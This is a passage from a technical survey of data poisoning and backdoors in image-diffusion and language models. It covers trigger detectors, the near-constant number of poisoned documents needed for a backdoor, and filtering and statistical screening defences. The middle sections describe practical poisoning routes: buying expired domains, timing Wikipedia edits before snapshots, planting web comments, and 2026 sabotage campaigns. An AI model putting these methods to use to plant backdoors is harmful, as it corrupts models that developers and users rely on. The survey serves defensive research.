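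Two defences, Elijah and TERD, take this approach. Elijah uses the distribution shift that a trigger causes during denoising, and Cao and colleagues note that it needs no real clean samples. TERD reconstructs the trigger and then analyses distributions to decide whether the model has a backdoor. Both were designed for models that generate without a prompt. Prompt triggers are harder to reconstruct because they can take many forms and words don't vary smoothly the way noise does.

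Recovering a trigger depends on it being the same every time. In *GoodDiffusion*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a backdoor as copy protection. Their image-restoration model works properly only if the input carries the owner's secret signature, and otherwise returns a warning picture. They show that a thief with the weights and a batch of clean image pairs can recover a fixed signature by gradient descent. They then trained a second network to compute a different signature for each image, and found no single pattern that unlocked the model for all of them.

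An attacker could presumably do the same with a trigger. The defender would be worse off than the thief, because the thief at least knows what a correctly restored picture looks like.

### Checking inputs while the model runs

A defender can examine each request instead of the model. This is fairly easy for noise triggers, because a trigger that random sampling would never draw is easy to recognise. In the patch example, a 32-by-32 image has 3,072 starting values. For ordinary noise, their squares add up to 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of 78. The trigger raises that average by 300, nearly four standard deviations. The DisDet detector uses statistical differences of this sort. A service that draws its own noise from a secure random number generator has little need for such a detector.

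To test a prompt, UFID perturbs it at random, generates several images and checks how similar they are. If the backdoor always produces the same picture, the images stay alike when they should vary. UFID needs no access to the model's internals, but it typically generates four images per prompt, which multiplies the computation.

*Backdoor Sentinel* introduces a detector that uses the model's noise estimates. At each step it computes

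$$\mathrm{TNC}_t = \mathrm{MSE}\left(\hat n_t,\ \hat n_{t-1}\right)$$

which is the mean squared difference between the noise estimates at neighbouring steps. On ordinary prompts the estimate changes smoothly. A trigger pulls generation off its normal path, and the difference jumps at some of the steps. The auditor needs a log of the noise estimates and 500 clean samples, but not the weights. From the clean samples the auditor computes the usual mean and standard deviation at each step, and flags a prompt if any step exceeds the mean by more than k standard deviations.

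The detector checks about 30 steps per prompt, so a limit of three standard deviations (k = 3) would flag about 4% of clean prompts if the values were Gaussian and independent. The detector uses values of k between 2.5 and 6, with the strictest limit at the steps where clean prompts vary most.

They compared the new detector, TNC-Detect, with three older ones on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using five attacks that use prompt triggers. An AUROC of 0.5 means random guessing.

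| Detector | What it needs | What it measures | Accuracy, VillanDiffusion | Accuracy, EvilEdit | Average accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield (better version) | Attention maps | Patterns in how the image attends to words | 72.4% | 49.1% | 56.5% | 0.627 |
| UFID | Generated images | Similarity after random changes | 91.9% | 54.2% | 64.5% | 0.648 |
| NaviT2I | Neuron activations | Change at the first step when a word is masked | 93.9% | 63.4% | 75.1% | 0.844 |
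| TNC-Detect | Noise estimates, 500 clean samples | Change between neighbouring steps | 96.2% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 0.908 |

All of the detectors do best on VillanDiffusion, which produces nearly the same picture every time. EvilEdit swaps one object for another and leaves the rest of the scene free to vary, so UFID does little better than guessing on it. TNC-Detect's developers reported these figures, and their comparison did not include Elijah or TERD.

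The advantage seems to carry over to newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different architecture and training target, a version of TNC-Detect adapted to the new sampler averaged 81.1% on two variants of one attack, while NaviT2I was at chance. However, TNC-Detect worked badly when the clean samples and the suspect prompts used different guidance weights, so an auditor needs separate baseline figures for each guidance setting. As with most detectors of this kind, an attacker who knows about it can train the backdoor to be harder to detect, though this usually lowers image quality.

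Even 86% accuracy is low for a service with millions of users. Suppose the 14% error rate applies equally to clean and triggered prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger. In a log of a million prompts, the detector would catch about 86 of the 100 triggered ones and flag about 140,000 clean ones. A stricter limit would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers. Unlike trigger recovery, an input-level check can find a backdoor only after someone has used it, because a log with no triggered prompts looks the same whether or not the model has a backdoor.

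A single confirmed detection can be enough to repair the model. *Backdoor Sentinel* rewords one flagged prompt in 100 ways, keeping the suspicious words. It then generates reference images with a model that doesn't misbehave on that prompt, and retrains the corrupt model mainly at the steps where the noise estimates jumped. This took about three minutes on one GPU and cut the average success rate of four attacks from 85% to 1.5%, with little change in ordinary image quality.

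Showing the model the trigger with a correct answer may be an important part of such repairs. Wan and colleagues retrained one of their language models on its fine-tuning data with every poisoned sample removed, but the backdoors still worked 74.5% to 95% of the time. When they kept the triggered pictures and replaced the poisoned answers with clean ones, the rate fell to 1% or less. They got the clean answers from the corrupted model itself by hiding the parts of each picture that most influenced its output.

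## How many poisoned samples are needed, and how they get in

Most papers on poisoning report the share of the training set that is poisoned, such as 10%. For a model trained on billions of web pages, even 0.1% is more material than most attackers could plant. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share, a bigger training set gives little protection and offers the attacker more places to plant them.

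*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) held the poisoned share of image-classifier training sets at 1%, varied the size of the sets, and found no consistent trend in attack success. It concluded that fixing the percentage isn't enough to compare attacks on datasets of different sizes.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Three false image-caption pairs among 3 million made it misclassify a chosen picture 40% of the time. The same proportion in a larger dataset, 15 false pairs among 15 million, worked only 20% of the time, though they write that a dataset five times larger "isn't much harder" to poison. Some of the gap may be chance, and the larger dataset is also noisier. The attack in *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) also needed more poisoned samples on the noisier dataset, and its success rate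 rose steeply once there were enough of them, then leveled off.

### A near-constant number of documents

The strongest evidence on how many poisoned samples an attack needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per weight, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training set and ran every combination with three random seeds.

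Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, they had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

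The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after training on about the same number of poisoned documents.

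The researchers also resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, using a trigger that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples. Each sample was less effective when many appeared in the same training step, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

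In the fine-tuning experiments, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. According to a formula fitted to the results, that hundredfold increase requires only three or four more poisoned samples. In the main experiment, larger models were trained on more clean data, which should dilute the poison, but they also learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The fine-tuning runs kept the model the same and still showed little dilution.

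### What competes with the poison

The formula for the poisoned share of a caption, ε_c = k_c/(n_c + k_c), explains most of this. If c is a trigger that no clean document contains, n_c is zero and ε_c is 100%, however much clean text the training set contains. An ideal learner would then need only one poisoned document, but a real network needs enough updates to learn and retain the pattern, which is presumably why 100 documents failed.

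Changing a common statistic is different because the number of poisoned samples needed grows in proportion to the number of clean ones. Suppose a dataset has a million photographs of faces, half of them smiling. To raise that share to 55%, an attacker has to add about 111,000 smiling faces. With 100 million photographs, the attacker has to add about 11 million.

The share of poisoned data also affects a model's overall quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matched pairs of language models, one on clean text and one with a share ε of its text corrupted. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to ε^a, where a is not a whole number. They prove that a smooth training problem would normally give a = 2, because a small share of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε and the clean loss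 is flat at its minimum. They attribute the different exponent to heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the signal. In a simplified regression that they solve exactly, a typical tail gives an exponent of 2/3 or 3/2, depending on how far the samples outnumber the dimensions. Cutting the poison share tenfold would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 or 32, respectively.

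| Aim of the attack | Clean data that compete | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | None | A minimum count |
| Corrupt a rare concept | The few samples with that caption | A count comparable to theirs |
| Corrupt a common concept | Many samples with that caption | A share of that caption |
| Change a common feature or association | The whole dataset | A share of the dataset |
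| Lower overall quality | The whole dataset | A share of the dataset |

Nightshade needed dozens of images in fine-tuning, a figure that belongs in the second row. Associative poisoning became detectable at 10% control, a fraction that belongs in the fourth row.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained language models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and measured how often the models gave a higher probability to statements favouring the first. They report the poison as a share of tokens, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the absolute amount can be calculated from the model's size.

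| Model size | Poison share | Poison tokens | Shift in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of poison gave similar shifts, even though its share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. There was no trigger, but ordinary web pages comparing these companies are probably rare, so there was little clean data to counteract the poison.

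### Where the count stops being constant

The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harder one, an unwanted action by a model that operates a computer, and tested it after several more stages of clean training. When poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, a rare trigger worked on 20% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as for gibberish, it worked on 1.4%, even though a prompt counted if just one of 32 attempts succeeded. Each figure comes from a single training run.

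Later training can also remove much of the effect. When Souly and colleagues simulated safety training on two of their backdoored models, the success rate fell below 30% in one and nearly to zero in the other. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, instruction tuning reduced the strongest shift in brand preference from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6.

Adding clean data can also strengthen a backdoor, which neither the number nor the share of poisoned samples would predict. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the model gave German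 answers to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael.

Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so that data alone doesn't teach the model to connect German with the name rather than the task. The clean lists show the same task without the name, which lets the model learn that the name is the trigger. The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a related experiment, cutting them from 600 to 100 while keeping the dataset the same size reduced the effect from 77% to 8%.

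Contrasting clean samples also make triggers more precise in image models. *Backdooring Bias ($B^2$) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2024) planted a bias meant to appear only when a prompt contains two trigger words. Adding clean samples with just one of the words made the bias appear much less often when a prompt contained only that word.

### No equivalent test for image diffusion

Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment for image diffusion models, which would train them from scratch on datasets of different sizes, each with the same number of poisoned images. The nearest result is for fine-tuning. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) describes an attack that makes Stable Diffusion reproduce a copyrighted picture. The effect was weak with about 118 poisoned images among 60,000 clean ones (0.2%), but an attacker could still collect about one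 infringing image on average.

Papers on diffusion backdoors usually report the poisoned share of the training data, not the number of poisoned images. Chou and colleagues, for instance, found that poisoning 20% was enough to backdoor a pretrained model of high-resolution faces. The argument about competing data should also apply to a rare word in a caption, since no clean image's caption would contain it. But we can't use that argument, or the figure of 250 documents for text, to estimate how many poisoned images it takes to backdoor a diffusion model.

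### Expired domains and timed edits

An attacker also has to get the samples into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can do this by buying expired domains. LAION-400M and similar datasets contain web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. The researchers estimated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

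The table shows what $1,000 would buy. The shares are lower bounds, and the last column multiplies them by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Images listed | Share for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 |

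For the same money, an attacker can buy a smaller share of LAION-2B-en than of the other three datasets, but about 90 times as many images as in CC-3M. Poison in LAION-2B-en can also spread, because smaller collections such as LAION-Aesthetics take most of their images from it.

An attacker who buys a domain controls its images but not their captions, so they have to look for URLs whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M. A CLIP model trained on that copy misclassified the chosen image 60% of the time. Developers who recaption their images would remove these mismatched pairs of images and captions.

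The researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month, each of which an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of real attacks on CC-3M and LAION-400M and found none. As a defence, they proposed publishing a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of each original image, and several datasets now do this. But discarding every image that doesn't match its hash would remove more than half of the CC-3M images that were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those 2.9 million images matched the original file, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the others.

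Attackers can poison crowdsourced text by timing their edits. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but model builders train on periodic snapshots that copy the articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the edit can stay in the snapshot even after editors undo it on the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, and for a median of 8.2% across other languages. They ignored bans and limits on editing, so a real attacker would probably poison far fewer. Copying articles in random order, or giving editors time to undo changes before the snapshot is final, would make the attack harder.

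### Comments, propaganda and fine-tuning sets

Graf and colleagues studied comments on ordinary websites and found them on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker trying pages at random would need about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training set. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. Both numbers are probably too low, since some sites block automated posting. The planted comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents on which the figure of 250 is based. Advertisements would not work because their content doesn't appear in the scraped text.

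DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports an audit that found material from the state-adjacent propaganda sources Pravda and Glassbridge in Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies much of the text used to train language models. The audit also found signs that models had absorbed some of this material.

Fine-tuning sets are smaller, so the same number of samples makes up a larger share. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply this data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, though there is much less research on how practical this is than on web poisoning.

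### The campaigns of 2026

Some people now openly encourage poisoning. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which reproduces a report in The Register, describes Poison Fountain, a project started by a handful of AI industry insiders. The project asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to poisoned data, which is computer code that looks correct but contains subtle errors. Red Hot Cyber reports that the participants don't believe regulation can work and see sabotage as the only way to stop AI development. It also reports that they were inspired by the finding that the number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant. AI Minor News Flash (2026) describes a related tool, Miasma, which feeds crawlers an endless stream of junk.

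Nobody has published a measurement of these campaigns' effect on any model. It isn't known how much of the material AI companies have collected, or how much gets through their filters.

The result that inspired Poison Fountain only weakly supports its plan. The 250 documents worked because nothing competed with their trigger. Faulty code without a trigger competes with all the correct code in the training set, so its effect should depend on its share. Making up even 1% of Souly and colleagues' largest training set would take about 1.5 million documents of the length they used, and commercial training sets are much larger. As with Nightshade, the campaigns may be better at raising the cost of filtering than at corrupting models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage. If faulty code did affect a model, much of the harm would fall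 on people who relied on its answers.

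## Screening the training data

Model developers can't stop people from buying expired domains or posting altered pictures, so they usually defend against poisoning by filtering the data before training. A filter scores each sample and discards the most suspicious ones. Each kind of filter misses poisoned samples that look normal by the measure it uses.

### What the common filters measure

Distance-based outlier removal turns each image into a list of features, usually with a pretrained network, and discards images that lie far from the rest. If the clean data follow N(0,1), a filter that discards everything more than 3 from the centre removes 0.3% of the clean data. It also removes essentially all poison drawn from N(10,1), but only 2.3% of poison drawn from N(1,1). A filter that measures the distance to the nearest neighbours can also miss many copies of one poisoned picture, because the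 copies are each other's neighbours.

A loss filter runs every sample through a model the builder already trusts and discards the samples with the largest errors. It can remove a picture of a cat captioned "dog", but it can also remove a clean picture of an unusual dog. Robust losses have the same weakness.

CLIP turns an image and its caption into vectors, and a low cosine similarity between the two suggests a mismatch. Collectors of web datasets already use this score to filter out badly captioned images. The filter works on dirty-label poison, but clean-label poison should mostly pass because its captions are accurate.

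Checking labels by hand can also miss poisoned data. Developers tune image generators on records of which of two images people prefer, called preference data. *The Alignment Illusion* describes an attack on this data. Blind relabelling reproduced the attacker's label for 92% of the poisoned pairs, so a consistency check would have kept those pairs.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

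Tran and colleagues proposed spectral signatures for classifiers in 2018. Poisoned samples share something, such as a trigger, so as a group they stretch the data in one direction, even if no single sample is extreme. The computation has four steps:

1. Take the n samples with a given label and record the features h₁, …, hₙ that a network trained on the suspect data computes for them, usually in one of its last layers.
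2. Centre the features by subtracting their average h̄ from each, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
3. Find the matrix's top singular direction v, the unit vector along which the centred features vary most.
4. Score each sample by its squared projection, (v·(hᵢ − h̄))², and remove the samples with the largest scores. Tran and colleagues removed 1.5 times as many samples as they expected to be poisoned, then retrained the model.

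The method works if the poison stretches the data more than any natural variation does. If the poisoned samples' average differs from the clean average by a vector Δ, and both groups have the same covariance Σ, the covariance of the whole set is

$$\Sigma + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

Suppose the clean features have variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is 4 because the set mixes daylight and night photographs. The poison's average lies 10 from the clean average in another direction. At ε = 5%, the variance in that direction is 1 + 0.0475 × 100 = 5.75, which exceeds 4, so v points toward the poison. Poisoned samples score about 90 and clean ones about 1, and removing the top 7.5% takes out all the poison and 2.6% of the clean samples. At ε = 1%, the variance is only 1.99, which is below 4, so v points from day to night and the filter discards genuine photographs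 with extreme lighting.

A text-to-image dataset has captions instead of class labels, and the choice of how to group the images greatly affects how far the poison must lie from the clean images to dominate a group. If 100 of 10 million images are poisoned, that distance would have to be about 550 for them to dominate the whole dataset. If those 100 share a caption with 4,000 clean images, a distance of about 11 is enough within that group.

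Screening also depends on which network supplies the features. A classifier trained on poisoned data tends to emphasise the trigger in its features, because the trigger predicts the label. A builder who screens data before training has to use another network's features, in which the poison may not stand out.

Activation clustering, also from 2018, starts from similar features. It compresses them to a few dimensions and splits each class into two clusters. If one cluster is much smaller than the other, the smaller one may be poisoned data. But a class can also split for reasons unrelated to poisoning. For example, a class of trains might split into steam and electric.

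### The filters that researchers tried against Nightshade

Shan and colleagues tested three detectors on Nightshade, using 300 poisoned images for each attacked concept. They set each detector to flag 10% of clean images.

| What the filter looks for | Nightshade images caught | Fall in attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| High training loss | 47% | Under 5% |
| Poor match between image and caption | 47% | Under 4% |
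| Unusual training gradients | Under 32% | Not reported |

The caption filter caught 89% of plain mismatched pairs at the same false-alarm rate. It does worse on Nightshade, whose pixel changes target the generator's encoder and hardly affect the features the filter uses.

The loss filter removed nearly half of the 300 poisoned images, but this hardly weakened the attack because 159 remained and Nightshade needs only about 100. A filter has to leave fewer poisoned images than the attack needs, so its detection rate is of little use without the total number of poisoned images.

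Shan and colleagues also considered looking for concepts that suddenly become more common. For the model they trained from scratch, adding 300 poisoned images raised a concept's frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the concepts attacked. Two random samples of 500,000 clean images differed by more than 30% on about 19% of concepts.

### LightShed and the contest with protective tools

A filter built for one family of attacks can do far better. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) report in *LightShed* that their detector caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. It can also remove the pixel changes that Nightshade makes. Nightshade and Glaze are free to download, so the researchers could generate protected images and train a network to recognise what the tools add. They report that a single model can recognise the output of several tools.

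Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, examined why these changes are detectable. They ran LightShed on nine artworks, each in a clean version and three protected ones. The changes were regular and closely followed the content of each picture, which helps explain why people overlook them but a trained network can detect them. Protecting a picture with both tools made the changes more detectable. Nine artworks are too few to show how much these results vary by style.

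Filters have at least one advantage against public poisoning tools, because anyone building a detector can download the tools and make examples with them. Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded over 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project page. The builder has no such examples from an attacker who keeps a method private, so the 99.98% figure is weak evidence of how well a detector would catch poison from an unknown source.

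Shan and colleagues argued that even perfect detection would benefit artists, because a company that discards every Nightshade image no longer trains on their work. LightShed weakens this argument, because a company could use it to restore the images and then train on them. Foerster says in a University of Cambridge account that artists who use tools like Nightshade still risk having their work used without consent. Her group shares its code only on request and for research, and wants to work with artists on stronger protection.

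### The base-rate problem

Suppose 100 of 10 million images are poisoned. A filter that catches 95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would remove 95 poisoned images and about 100,000 clean ones, so only about one in 1,050 flagged images would be poisoned.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the builder does with the flagged images. Filters tend to flag unusual images, so discarding the flagged 1% could remove most images of a rare skin condition, whereas losing a random 1% would do little harm. Checking the flagged images by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 280 hours. The builder also can't tell from the number of flags whether an attack took place, because a clean dataset of the same size would produce about 100,000 flags, give or take 300, and the attack adds only 94.

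Precision figures from experiments can hide this problem. Shan and colleagues report that 73% of the images their loss filter flagged were poisoned. The filter caught 47% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, which implies that more than a third of the test images were poisoned. If only 100 images in 10 million were poisoned, the same filter would remove 47 of them and a million clean ones.

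LightShed raised no false alarms in testing, which would avoid the problem if its true false-alarm rate were zero, but a test can only put an upper limit on that rate. A detector that raises none on 1,000 clean images could still have a rate of 0.3%, which would wrongly flag about 30,000 images in a dataset of 10 million.

Narrowing the search helps more than modestly improving the filter. If the builder already suspects one caption, which covers 4,000 clean images and all 100 poisoned ones, the 95% filter flags 95 poisoned images and 40 clean ones, so most of the flags are correct. Removing only the images that two different filters both flag would also help, but less than multiplying their error rates suggests, because both filters are likely to flag an unusual clean picture.

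### Poison that no single sample reveals

Some filters compare samples with each other. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a small set of poisoned samples has to push the model in the same direction, so the samples probably share something that the attacker can't easily remove. For each image, the filter finds the ten most similar images and checks whether their captions resemble its own. It then checks whether samples with similar captions also have similar images. It also counts how often short phrases recur, and tests whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. It then looks for samples that rank near the top on several of these measures.

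Across 19 attacks on models that match or describe images, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. Filtering by CLIP's agreement score removed an average of 36.5% of the poison and 4.6% of the clean data. The share of poison it removed ranged from nearly all in some attacks to none in two that use plausible pairs. The researchers didn't test image generators.

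The new filter also had failures that its average doesn't show. In one attack, it removed 91% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of that attack, removing only the poison the filter had found left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison left 1.6%. In tests of another attack at different contamination levels, the filter missed the poison at all four levels below 5%. It also removed 5–10% of the data in clean single-source datasets and 20% in a clean mixed-source one.

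Associative poisoning gives screening even less to detect, because it swaps genuine photographs for other genuine ones. A filter that scores images one at a time gives a photograph the same score whether it belongs in the dataset or an attacker added it. In the CelebA attack, such a filter could remove every photograph of a man with high cheekbones or keep them all, but it couldn't identify the ones the attacker added. Only the number of these photographs is wrong, so the builder needs some idea of the correct number to detect the attack.

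### Provenance, hashes and influence

Provenance records, which note where each sample came from and when, let the builder compare sources. If several companies supply face photographs, and high cheekbones go with being male in only one company's pictures, the builder has found both the anomaly and its likely source. The builder can also use the records to trace a confirmed poisoned sample to its source and remove everything else from there. If all 100 poisoned images came from a website that supplied 2,000, dropping the website discards 1,900 clean images instead of 100,000.

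An attacker can get around this by spreading poison over many sources, or by buying a domain with a good record. Dataset hashes help against bought domains, but they show only that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed. If an artist poisoned a picture with Nightshade before the dataset's publisher collected it, the picture will still match its hash.

Influence estimates work backwards from a bad output y to the training samples that encouraged it. A training step of size a on sample z changes the model's loss on y by approximately

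$$-a\,\nabla \ell(z)\cdot\nabla \ell(y)$$

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. If the two gradients point the same way, training on z made y more likely. Adding this up over versions of the model saved during training gives each sample a total, and the builder can inspect the samples with the highest totals. Unlike an outlier score, this can pick out a sample that looks ordinary but did damage.

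The method needs a trained model, an example of the bad output and a gradient for every suspect sample, which takes a lot of computation for a large dataset. It also works poorly on associative poisoning, because a genuine photograph of a man with high cheekbones trains the model toward the same output as one the attacker added.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the official text as now amended. Article 10 requires data governance covering how providers collect data and where the data come from. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures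 to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components.

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, so generating images doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based.

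The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

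The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in those rules and in Article 15. Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 sets a threshold for how much poisoned data a filter must catch.

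## Testing whether generated samples match a trusted set

Poisoned data that gets past the filters can still affect what the model generates. A builder can check for this by comparing generated samples with a reference set, which contains samples that the builder trusts to come from the clean distribution. Any two sets of samples differ a little by chance, so the builder needs a statistical test to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

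A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. The builder computes a test statistic, a single number that tends to be larger the more the two sets differ. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. The builder chooses a false-alarm rate in advance, usually 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the distributions differ by a stated amount. A program that ignores the samples and rejects at random 5% of the time has the correct false-alarm rate, but its power is also only 5%.

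### How many samples a small shift takes

Suppose 1% of faces in the clean distribution wear an eyepatch, and 2% of the model's faces do. If the builder takes n samples from each side and compares the two rates, p₁ and p₂, the requirement is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the two z values from the bell curve are 1.96 and 0.84. The formula then gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 samples from each side. On average, the reference set would contain 23 eyepatches and the generated set 46. Telling 1% from 1.5% takes about 7,700 samples from each side.

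Generated samples are usually easier to get than trusted ones, but generating more can't make up for having too few trusted samples. Even if the builder knew the model's rate exactly, the reference set would need about 1,300 images.

A builder who doesn't know what the attacker changed has to compare many features. With 40 independent features, each tested at a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean model has an 87% chance of failing at least one test. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. The table shows what is required to tell 1% from 2% after this correction.

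| Comparisons | False-alarm rate for each | Samples from each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2,300 |
| 40 (features) | 0.125% | 4,900 |
| 780 (pairs of those features) | 0.0064% | 6,900 |
| 50 million (pairs from a dictionary of 10,000) | 0.0000001% | 14,300 |

Making fifty million comparisons takes only about six times as many samples as making one. The rarity of combinations is a bigger problem. If two independent features each occur in 1% of images, they occur together in 0.01%. Distinguishing that rate from 0.02% while searching 780 pairs takes about 700,000 generated samples and as many trusted ones.

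Associative poisoning is easier to find because it changes common pairs of attributes. If an attacker poisons 10% of CelebA at full strength, the share of training images showing men with high cheekbones rises from 13% to about 16%. Testing all 780 pairs would take about 6,900 samples each from the model and the trusted set if the model reproduced the whole shift, and about 26,000 each if it reproduced half.

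An attack on one prompt can be even easier to detect if the builder tests each prompt separately. In Pan and colleagues' main experiment, 73% of the images for the garbage-truck prompt carried a stamp. Comparing stamp rates in 20 trusted and 20 generated images would catch this more than 90% of the time, even after correcting for testing 1,000 prompts. But the builder would have to think to count stamps. The next three tests don't need a list of features to check.

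### The kernel two-sample test

A kernel k(x, y) is a function that scores how similar two samples are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p, g) = \mathbb{E}\left[k(x, x')\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k(y, y')\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(x, y)\right]$$

Here x and x′ come from the clean distribution p, and y and y′ from the learned distribution g. If p and g are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With some kernels, including the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x−y‖²/2σ²), the MMD is zero only if p and g are the same.

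The builder needs two sets of samples and a kernel, and finds the threshold by permutation:

1. Compute the MMD between the reference set and the generated set.
2. Pool all the samples, shuffle them, split them into two sets of the original sizes, and compute the MMD again. Repeat this, for example, 999 times.
3. Count the shuffles whose MMD is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

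If the null hypothesis is true, the real split is statistically no different from a random shuffle, so the false-alarm rate is correct at any sample size.

MMD is poor at detecting a small share of poisoned samples because it averages over all the samples. Suppose a poisoned model reproduces its training distribution exactly, so that g = (1−ε)p + εq, where p is the trusted distribution and q is the poison. Then MMD²(p, g) = ε² MMD²(p, q). At a contamination share of 5%, MMD² is 1/400 of its value for a wholly poisoned model. If the poison is obvious, inspecting generated images individually works much better, because a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

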